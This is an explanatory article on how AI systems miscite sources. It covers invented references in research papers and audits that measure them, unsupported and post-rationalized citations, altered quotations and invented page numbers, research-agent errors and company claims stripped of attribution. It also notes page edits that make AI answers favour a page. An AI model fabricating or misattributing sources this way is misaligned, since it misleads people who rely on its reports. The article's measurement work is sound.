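Rao and Callison-Burch then added a program called clibib, which fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases without using a model. In the version that worked best, the model wrote its entry as before. Clibib then fetched the record, and the model revised its entry field by field, giving the database priority. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8 per cent of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude instead had to search, call clibib and write the entry in one process, they introduced errors into 4.8 per cent of such fields.

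The test's design favours clibib in two ways. The researchers used clibib to build much of the answer key, so entries it corrects score well partly because they draw on the same databases. In the two-step version, clibib also received the paper's web address or DOI from the benchmark's data, while in the one-step version the model had to find it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much separating the steps helps on its own. The general approach still seems sound for page numbers and DOIs, because a model writing from memory is unlikely to improve on a publisher's record.

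### Estimating the total in published work

These tests leave out the author, who may notice a bad reference and delete it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three contain preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of biomedical journal articles, of which the study used a random tenth.

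Zhao and colleagues used a program to search two large catalogues for each cited title, and it found 95.1 per cent of them. A model then helped to remove non-academic items and correct misread titles, which left 1.54 per cent unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar reduced that share. Some real works always escape such a search, because a catalogue lacks a small journal or a title contains a typing error. The researchers therefore measured the unmatched rate before language models became popular and counted only the excess above it as invented.

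The calculation is easiest to follow with small invented numbers for a single archive.

| | One month in 2022 | One month in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| References without a match | 300 | 1,100 |
| Share without a match | 0.30% | 0.55% |
| Expected at the 2022 rate | 300 | 600 |
| Excess | 0 | 500 |

The estimated rate of invented references in the 2025 month is 500 out of 200,000, or 0.25 per cent. This assumes that the rate of ordinary failures would have stayed at 0.30 per cent. If it had risen to 0.40 per cent for some other reason, such as more citations of obscure reports, ordinary failures would account for 800 references and the estimate of invented references would fall to 300. The assumption of a constant rate has some support, because the real unmatched rates stayed fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022.

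Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea through a regression. Their estimates for August 2025 are as follows.

| Collection | Share of references | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. Their data end in August, so the figure assumes the trend continued for the rest of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August number comes from PubMed Central, and that part is evidently scaled up from the result for the random tenth.

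The method may also miss some invented references. It accepts a reference as valid if several papers in Google Scholar cite the same title, but Zhao and colleagues themselves find a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as references in other papers. An invented reference can therefore pass as real if enough authors copy it.

Invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had none grew by only 0.1. People whose papers contained invented references tended to have published less before 2023 than comparable authors, and rates were highest for those who wrote alone or in small teams. Models seem to cite well-known names disproportionately, whether or not the work exists. When an invented reference named a real researcher,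 that person had on average 68.8 per cent more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Naser found that the real papers models cited were also typically far more cited than others in their fields.

### How many get past moderators and journals

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, a far higher share than in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8 per cent of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably reject these manuscripts for other faults.

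Journals removed few invented references from the papers they published. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3 per cent of the non-existent references were still present. This figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure how many invented references journals keep out. A July 2026 study by Topaz's group found 37.2 invented references per 10,000 papers on medRxiv, a preprint site for medicine, and 16.4 per 10,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to Business News This Week. Journals may be rejecting some of the worst manuscripts, but researchers who post preprints may also differ from those who don't.

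### Checking references one by one

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) tried to identify individual invented references in about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Their letter, *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, calls a reference fabricated if its claimed title matches no existing publication. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the system retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared its title with the cited one. If the titles differed, the system applied several filters to remove false alarms and then searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref (the main registry of DOIs), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified a reference as fabricated if the title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title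 existed under another identifier.

The system found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 level. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, which is the twelvefold rise often given in news reports. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two. In a 2025 paper on a narrow surgical technique, however, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated and credited to real urologists. Doctors' guidelines draw on review articles, which had a rate 57 per cent higher than other papers.

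The system's precision was 91 per cent, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may be false alarms. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists the system's unknown recall among the audit's limits, along with the exclusion of references without a PubMed identifier. Publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to 林.

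The same group extended the work to physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing in a PNAS study. Columbia's release gives the publication date as 26 October 2026, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* gives 3 November. The researchers checked 21.6 million references with DOIs in 500,000 papers and flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8 per cent were fabricated. The share of papers affected rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Over a third of the flagged references were in 27 papers that had five or more each. From the rates in each field, the researchers estimate that about 8,500 of the roughly 7 million papers in these fields over the period contain at least one such reference.

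The two research groups disagree about which fields have the worst problem. Zhao and colleagues found high rates in the social sciences and computer science. In the PNAS study, physics had the highest rate, at 25.6 affected papers per 10,000, while computer science and AI had 11.1. The PNAS study's restriction to references with DOIs may explain part of the difference. In Rao and Callison-Burch's benchmark, only 70 per cent of the highly cited AI papers had a DOI, compared with all of those in medicine, materials science and quantum computing. An audit that relies on DOIs therefore covers less of what computer scientists cite.

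### Why the two totals are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for a single month, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate of 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 equals about 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 references for August 2025, about twenty times as high.

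Much of the gap probably comes from which references were checked. The Lancet audit began with about 126 million references and verified only 97.1 million. An invented reference has no genuine identifier, so a check that starts from identifiers skips it unless someone has attached a false one. The article by Hallam and Oduya, for example, carries no identifier, so this audit would not have examined it. A search by title would have found no such article.

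The two groups also treat doubtful cases differently. Topaz and colleagues accuse individual papers, so they filter heavily to avoid false accusations and probably miss some true cases. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total without singling out papers, and their estimate includes anything that has raised the rate of unmatched references since 2022, whether or not a model was responsible. The Lancet count, minus its false alarms, is best read as a minimum for the references that could be checked. The larger estimate is probably closer to the true scale, but it depends on the baseline having stayed flat. Both groups find a steep rise from 2024 onwards, and that finding is much firmer than either total.

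### Conference papers

Chen and colleagues note that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found over 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. All of them had passed peer review. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Cho Kyung-hyun, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, apologised publicly after a NeurIPS paper he co-authored was found to contain invented references.

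Zhao and colleagues cite two further counts. Another GPTZero report found more than 50 hallucinations at ICLR 2026, a similar conference, and a study by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found 300 affected papers at conferences of the ACL, the main association for research on language technology. Both are counts of suspected cases, not rates, and they come from fields where AI use is especially high. They show that expert reviewers miss invented references, but they can't be generalized to all research.

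### What the counts reveal about the cause

Neither method can show that a model wrote a particular reference. In the example above, 500 of the 1,100 unmatched references are excess, so any one of them has a 45 per cent chance of being excess, but the calculation cannot identify which ones are. Topaz and colleagues identify individual references, but a missing title is not evidence of who or what made it up. They mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as explanations, which can overlap because a paper mill can use a chatbot. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) adds that authors' mistakes may account for some of the references in the PNAS study.

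The evidence that AI is a major cause of invented references comes from patterns across many papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated language model use in each arXiv subfield from the wording of abstracts, and found that subfields with more use tended to have higher rates of invented references (a correlation of 0.44). The same relation held for individual papers. Authors in a hurry may use AI more and check their references less, so the correlation alone does not prove that a model produced the invented references.

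ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the steep rise in invented references began around mid-2024, and the two groups explain the delay differently. Topaz and colleagues point out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submitted paper. That may account for part of the delay in PubMed Central, but the rise began at about the same time on arXiv, where preprints do not wait for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came from AI search and research assistants, which arrived later and produce references automatically. If they are right, adding search to models may have increased the number of invented references in print, even if it made each reference less likely to be invented, because more authors began to let models choose their sources.

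## Does a real citation support the sentence it follows?

When a model can search the web, most of its citations lead to pages that exist, but the reader still has to check whether the page contains the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It notes that citations, as usually displayed, often show only that the source exists. The procurement memo cites page 4 of the contract, which exists but sets no response time, so the citation doesn't support the memo's claim.

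### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. It covers every sentence about the outside world, even obvious ones, and a sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Human raters judge support using Rashkin and colleagues' attribution test.

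A citation that supports only part of a sentence can still count towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite a separate page for each benefit.

Suppose that a later draft of the Tarnbrook memo has four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | Cited files | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
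|---|---|---|---|
| "A subscription costs £11.50 per user per month." | Contract (supports all of it), brochure (supports none) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "The trial lasted six weeks, and the head of payroll complained that the payroll software could not read the exports." | Trial report (first half), meeting notes (second half) | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "The supplier must respond to urgent faults within one hour." | Contract, page 4 (supports none) | No | 0 of 1 |
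| "More than 300 clinics already use Tarnbrook Rota." | None | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent, and citation precision is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. If the agent had left out the citation to the meeting notes, the second sentence would not be fully supported, its citation to the trial report would not count, and both measures would fall to 25 per cent.

Either measure can mislead on its own. An agent that attached all five files to all four sentences would keep its recall of 50 per cent, but only 3 of its 20 citations would count. An agent that cited only the contract for the price would have perfect precision but a recall of 25 per cent. Counting by sentence is also rather coarse, since one sentence can contain several claims. Some later tests score each claim separately. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces this practice to a 2023 benchmark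 called ALCE.

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang applied their measures to four search engines that wrote answers with citations, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence. These rates are out of date because the models behind them are several generations old. They also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). This is probably because some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less relevant to the question. The pattern may not hold for other engines, since the study covered only four.

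### How a real source ends up behind the wrong sentence

Some systems write the answer first, from training knowledge, and then search for a page to cite for each statement. A model that receives documents before it writes can do something similar. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their hypothetical example, a model must name the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. The model learned the answer in training, so it may cite either document just because it contains the word "Berlin". If it cites the first, the citation is correct even though the document did not influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

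Having a model find a citation after it has written the sentence is harmless when the reader only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It is riskier for disputed claims, because a search for pages that support a finished sentence is likely to miss pages that contradict it.

Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then added short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other documents and asked again. A phrase alone doesn't support an answer, so the model should not have cited the altered documents for it. It did cite them in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had earlier cited it for something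 else.

Wallat and colleagues report in their abstract that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from text planted to provoke the error, so it is not a rate for ordinary use. Adding "Emperor penguin" to a page about penguins also brings it closer to supporting the sentence than adding the same words to a random page, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment covered one model from 2024, and the researchers say further work must establish whether other models behave the same way.

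A passage can also lose necessary context when software extracts it from a document. Suppose the Tarnbrook brochure says "Our engineers respond to urgent faults within one hour" under the heading "Premium support", which the clinics have not bought. Without the heading, the passage seems to support the memo's claim. Wallat and colleagues added the page title to each passage, which helps, but this would not restore a heading from halfway down the page.

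AI assistants also leave out context in real answers. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how AI assistants answered questions about the news. In one answer, Perplexity stated that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions, without mentioning that its source was a satirical column.

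Errors also arise when a model combines two sources. The British fact-checker Full Fact asked five chatbots how many migrants had reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result, 12,210, includes the arrivals on 1 August. Both original figures were accurate, so checking each against its source would not reveal the mistake.

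Another common fault is dropping the words that limit a claim. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", but the interview it cited gave this as a Czech politician's opinion. Perplexity made a different mistake, treating a lack of coverage as a denial. It found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the site, he had not made one.

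Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. But a model produces a quotation the way it produces the rest of its text, by choosing probable words, and a synonym may be nearly as probable as the original. The BBC quoted a union leader as saying her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the EBU study, 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes had significant problems with those quotes, ranging from 4 per cent for Copilot to 20 per cent for Gemini. Some quotations appeared to be wholly invented, and others were real but credited to the wrong person. Readers can detect an altered quotation by searching the cited page for the quoted words, unless the original is in another language.

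### How page references go wrong

Systems that search long documents usually give the model only a few passages. Suppose the Tarnbrook trial report is a PDF with four unnumbered pages at the front, so the page with "12" printed at the bottom is the sixteenth page of the file. The finding about missed shifts is on that page.

The software first extracts the text. It may discard the printed page number "12" as clutter or leave it in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page. It then splits the text into passages of a fixed length. Wallat and colleagues used passages of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, and gave the model the five that best matched the question. Such splits ignore page breaks, so a passage can start on page 12 and end on page 13.

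Unless the software stores a page number with each passage, the model never receives one. If it does, the number may well be the page's position in the file, because a program can count pages more easily than it can read the printed numbers. A finding on the sixteenth page of the file is then cited as page 16, or page 15 if the program counts from zero. Typing 16 into a PDF viewer will probably bring up the right page, but a reader with a paper copy will turn to the wrong one.

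If the user asks for page references and the model has no page number, it is likely to supply a plausible one, just as the agent in the procurement case supplied the figure of 300 clinics. A contents list among the passages may make the invented number more plausible.

A wrong page number can make a supported claim look unsupported, so a reader who finds nothing on the cited page should search the whole document before rejecting the claim. This search is easier if the citation includes a few exact words from the source. The tests described below compare claims with whole web pages or files, so they don't measure how often page numbers are wrong.

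### Medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built an automated test called SourceCheckup. They collected 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, UpToDate's reference articles for doctors and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. Five models answered the 1,200 questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source in the same answer.

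Depending on the model, between about half and 90 per cent of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. Of the five models, only GPT-4 with web search could look for sources. About 30 per cent of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one.

These two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. GPT-4 had found 330 statements in a sample of 72 answers that a doctor checked, or between four and five per answer. If each statement independently had a 70 per cent chance of being supported, only about a fifth of answers of that length would be fully supported. Just over half of the search version's answers were fully supported, so its unsupported statements probably were clustered, assuming that its answers were about as long.

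The test counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, even when the model attached a different source to that sentence, so the rate of misplaced citations could be higher than 30 per cent. GPT-4 was the judge, and its judgements matched the majority view of three doctors on 88 per cent of 284 pairs of statements and sources. On average, the doctors agreed with one another less often than that.

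Wu and colleagues collected the answers in January 2024, and the companies have since replaced all five models. The 30 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to current products, but the finding that a working link can fail to support its statement does not depend on one model. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* cites work from 2026 that found the same problem.

### News answers

The EBU study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Broadcasters from 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions in 14 languages, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent.

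The 31 per cent rate of significant sourcing problems includes answers with no sources at all, so it does not measure only bad citations. The EBU found that 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Gemini also often attributed claims to a broadcaster while linking to a different organisation or to nothing. Without Gemini, the rate falls to 18 per cent.

The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. The journalists also had a stake in the results, because they were checking how assistants treated their own employers' work and the EBU was calling for AI companies to be held to account. The EBU's detailed examples are easier to verify than its overall rates, which depend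 on what each journalist considered significant.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In its part of the two studies, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent, although the first round had used paid versions of some assistants. The comparison is rough because it rests on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and the method changed slightly.

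Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa (PBC), a Polish company that studies press readership, presented a repeat of the study in January 2026. PBC put 60 queries to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports significant errors in 46 per cent of answers, almost the same as the EBU's 45 per cent. The sourcing figures also look similar, despite an underlying difference.

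| Assistant | EBU, significant sourcing problems | PBC, significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 38% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 17% |
| Copilot | 15% | Not tested |
| Gemini | 72% | No rate, marked "no sources" |
| Overall | 31% | 27% |

PBC's overall figure apparently leaves out Gemini, since it matches the average for ChatGPT and Perplexity alone. The EBU included Gemini and counted missing sources as a problem. For the two assistants scored in both studies, PBC found more sourcing problems than the EBU. The Polish results therefore confirm that the problem exists outside the EBU's study, but not the rate of about 30 per cent.

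Companies have released many newer models since these tests. The October 2025 figures were still in use when the EBU called for AI regulation at a UN event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and there appears to be no newer round of the study. Full Fact's test, which ran for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, covers more recent versions, but it measured accuracy, consistency and whether answers were up to date, so it cannot show whether citations have improved.

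### Research agents that write long reports

A research agent searches the web repeatedly and then writes a report from what it collects. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a search tool, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and a fetch tool, which returns the full text of a page. An agent that cites a page after seeing only the extract may miss a qualification further down the page.

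Systems differ in whether they search or write first. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one called TTD-DR that starts with a rough draft, then repeatedly searches and revises it. Any sentence that survives from the first draft needs a citation found afterwards, so it carries the risk that Wallat and colleagues describe.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from two benchmarks. A 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks checked whether each cited web page supported the claim. The page supported the claim for 78 per cent of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent from Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 60 citations would contain about 13 unsupportive citations if written by Deep Research and about 4 if written by Claude. DRACO, a 2026 benchmark, uses 100 tasks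 drawn from real use of Perplexity's product. The best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy.

The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower DRACO score does not mean that research agents became worse. Both results predate the April 2026 paper that summarises them, so they do not cover systems released since then.

Even the better scores may be too high. The paper reports that between 3 and 13 per cent of the web addresses examined were fabricated, and that existing benchmarks don't check for this. If a report has 100 citations, of which 10 lead nowhere and 81 support their claims, a test that scores only the 90 working links would give it 90 per cent instead of 81.

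Many research systems divide the work among several agents, and a claim can change at each handover. If three agents in a row each preserved 95 per cent of claims accurately, only about 86 per cent would reach the final report intact. Developers can't tell from a bad citation in the finished report whether the error began in a summary of the page or in the final draft. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes locating such errors by scoring each agent's sentences separately. Its experiment covers three open-source systems on 20 tasks, with about 200 sentences per agent.

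According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, no current benchmark traces a claim from its citation to the supporting passage and then checks whether the source is reliable. A research agent could therefore accurately quote the Tarnbrook brochure's claim of a 40 per cent saving in managers' time and earn full marks for the citation, even though the figure comes only from the company selling the product.

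## How does a company's claim about itself become a stated fact?

A company's claim about itself, such as the 40 per cent saving in the Tarnbrook brochure, becomes a stated fact when someone repeats it without saying whose claim it is, even if nobody invents anything.

### How the owner disappears

Suppose a trade magazine writes about the brochure, and a year later someone at another clinic asks an AI system whether scheduling software saves time. The wording might change like this.

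| Where it appears | Wording | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Brochure | "Tarnbrook Rota cuts the time managers spend on rotas by 40 per cent." | Nothing, since the reader can see that the seller wrote it |
| Article, third paragraph | "Tarnbrook says its program cuts the time managers spend on rotas by 40 per cent." | Nothing |
| Article, headline | "Rota software cuts managers' paperwork by 40 per cent" | The company's name and the word "says" |
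| Search result | The headline and the first line of the article | The third paragraph |
| AI summary | "Scheduling software reduces administrative work by 40 per cent." | The fact that the figure concerns one product and one task |

The journalist attributed the claim to Tarnbrook, but only in the article's third paragraph. A research agent that reads only the search result misses the attribution, and one that opens the article may still drop "Tarnbrook says" from its summary.

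The summary's citation now leads to a magazine, which looks more independent than a brochure. A reader who follows the link will find the 40 per cent figure there and may stop checking.

### When copies look like confirmation

If three magazines repeat a claim from a company's brochure, an AI system may find three sources that agree. Their agreement adds little evidence, because all three depend on the brochure. Search can make this worse, because a system that picks the passages most similar to the question will score near-identical copies about the same, so they can make up most of the few passages it retrieves.

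Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that the saving is real, and that an independent trial would find it 90 per cent of the time if it is real and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. One positive trial raises the odds from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Three separate positive trials raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. Three articles about the same trial leave the probability at 75 per cent. If the articles are about the supplier's brochure instead, it stays at about 50 per cent, because the supplier would probably print the figure whether or not the saving was real.

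In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents, which said that 55 per cent of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. It gave "KPMG research" as the source. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* points out that KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71 per cent for a similar statement, and the previous year's survey gave 64 per cent. Trade publications repeated the 55 per cent figure and chatbots now cite the report, but the only evidence for the number is still KPMG's own claim.

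GPTZero says the discrepancy may have a plausible explanation, such as a different survey. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* omits that possibility and says the two figures contradicted each other. Criticism of a company can therefore lose its qualifications, just as the company's own claims can.

### What models weigh when sources disagree

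A better-informed page may contradict the brochure, so it matters which one a model follows. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested how models handle conflicting pages, using disputed questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected web pages on each side through Google and gave a model two paragraphs at a time, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". The model had to answer from those paragraphs alone. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

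The five models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, are now several generations old. For all of them except GPT-4, paragraphs that closely resembled the question won more often. Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs to see what changed the result. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had no effect or made a paragraph win less often. Stating at the top that the text was about the question made it win clearly more often.

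This would favour promotional pages. A supplier can put "Does Tarnbrook Rota save managers time?" at the top of a page and answer it in the next sentence, while a trial report may give its answer under a heading such as "Secondary outcomes". Wan and colleagues note that companies could use such edits to get their products mentioned more often in AI answers, and they cite 2023 work on making web pages more prominent in those answers.

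But the experiment doesn't show that models ignore who published a page. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so the text often didn't show whether it came from a regulator or a manufacturer. They also compared only two paragraphs at a time, so they didn't test whether five copies of a claim would outweigh one original study in a model's answer.

Asking a model which source it trusts may not help much either. Wan and colleagues had models rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were, and the ratings had little relation to which paragraphs won. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) varied the credibility, detail and recency of the evidence it gave to models and measured their confidence. Conflicting evidence tended to lower confidence, but not by a statistically significant amount, so a confident answer is weak evidence that the sources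 agreed.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

When people repeat a company's claim, they sometimes drop its limits as well as its attribution. LexisNexis, which sells legal databases, advertised an AI research product with "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, this means only that the links lead to real legal documents, but a lawyer could easily take it to mean that the answers are reliable.

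In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 legal questions, some of which contained false assumptions. They fixed their method in advance and counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of cases, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. The narrow promise about links could still have been true despite these results. The products dated from 2024, so the rates can't be applied to what the companies sell now.

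### A score without its test conditions

In September 2026 OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that the test has almost nothing left to measure. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI system plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives results for two set-ups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

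In the standard set-up, every company's model gets the same simple interface and selects which notes to keep as it plays. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
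|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. So the set-up accounts for much of the 99.9 per cent, and the figure means little to a reader who doesn't know which set-up produced it.

OpenAI discloses the set-up in a footnote, saying that it changed two settings to better match real-world use and that the changes do not specifically target this test. But its table compares Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested with the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch story repeated this comparison without the caveat. Software that extracts the table as plain text can also lose the footnote, because the footnote number 1 after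 Astra's score can run into the next figure and turn Sol's 7.8 per cent into 17.8.

A bad version of the claim would be: "GPT-6 Astra has solved ARC-AGI-3, scoring 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for its predecessor." An accurate version would be: "ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard set-up, compared with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and OpenAI cites this figure when it says that the model saturates the test." A shorter accurate version is the headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, which includes both of Astra's results.

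OpenAI has a reasonable case for its set-up. In July 2026 it had already published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features switched on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded that general-purpose settings are fair if they are available to all customers, they were not developed for the test, and companies clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize itself published the 99.9 per cent figure, so it does not rest on OpenAI's word alone, but OpenAI chose to highlight that figure and to use the word "saturates".

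The Decoder reports that Sol scored 38.3 per cent with those features and 7.8 per cent in the official set-up, nearly a fivefold increase. But the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold increase. The two scores may therefore come from different sets of games, in which case the difference between them would not measure the effect of the settings.

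### Reporting a finding by a company that sells the remedy

GPTZero reported in June 2026 that only five of the 45 citations in the KPMG report accurately pointed to real sources. GPTZero has an interest in this finding, because its article ends by inviting readers to try the company's own citation checker.

According to GPTZero, 28 of the 40 faulty citations in KPMG's report pointed to real sources but had a paraphrased title or other wrong details, and the other 12 were too vague to identify. The 40 should therefore not be read as a count of invented references. GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the case studies that cited them. The counts below combine its two lists.

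| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Real source, wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to identify (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Twelve citations fully supported their claims. Eleven of these had wrong details, and only one was among the five "accurate" citations. The famous figure of five in 45 is therefore a poor measure of how much of the report was true. The 14 citations that did not support their claims are more serious. One case study said that the Japanese railway JR East was using AI agents to recommend journeys, but its citation appears to lead to a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

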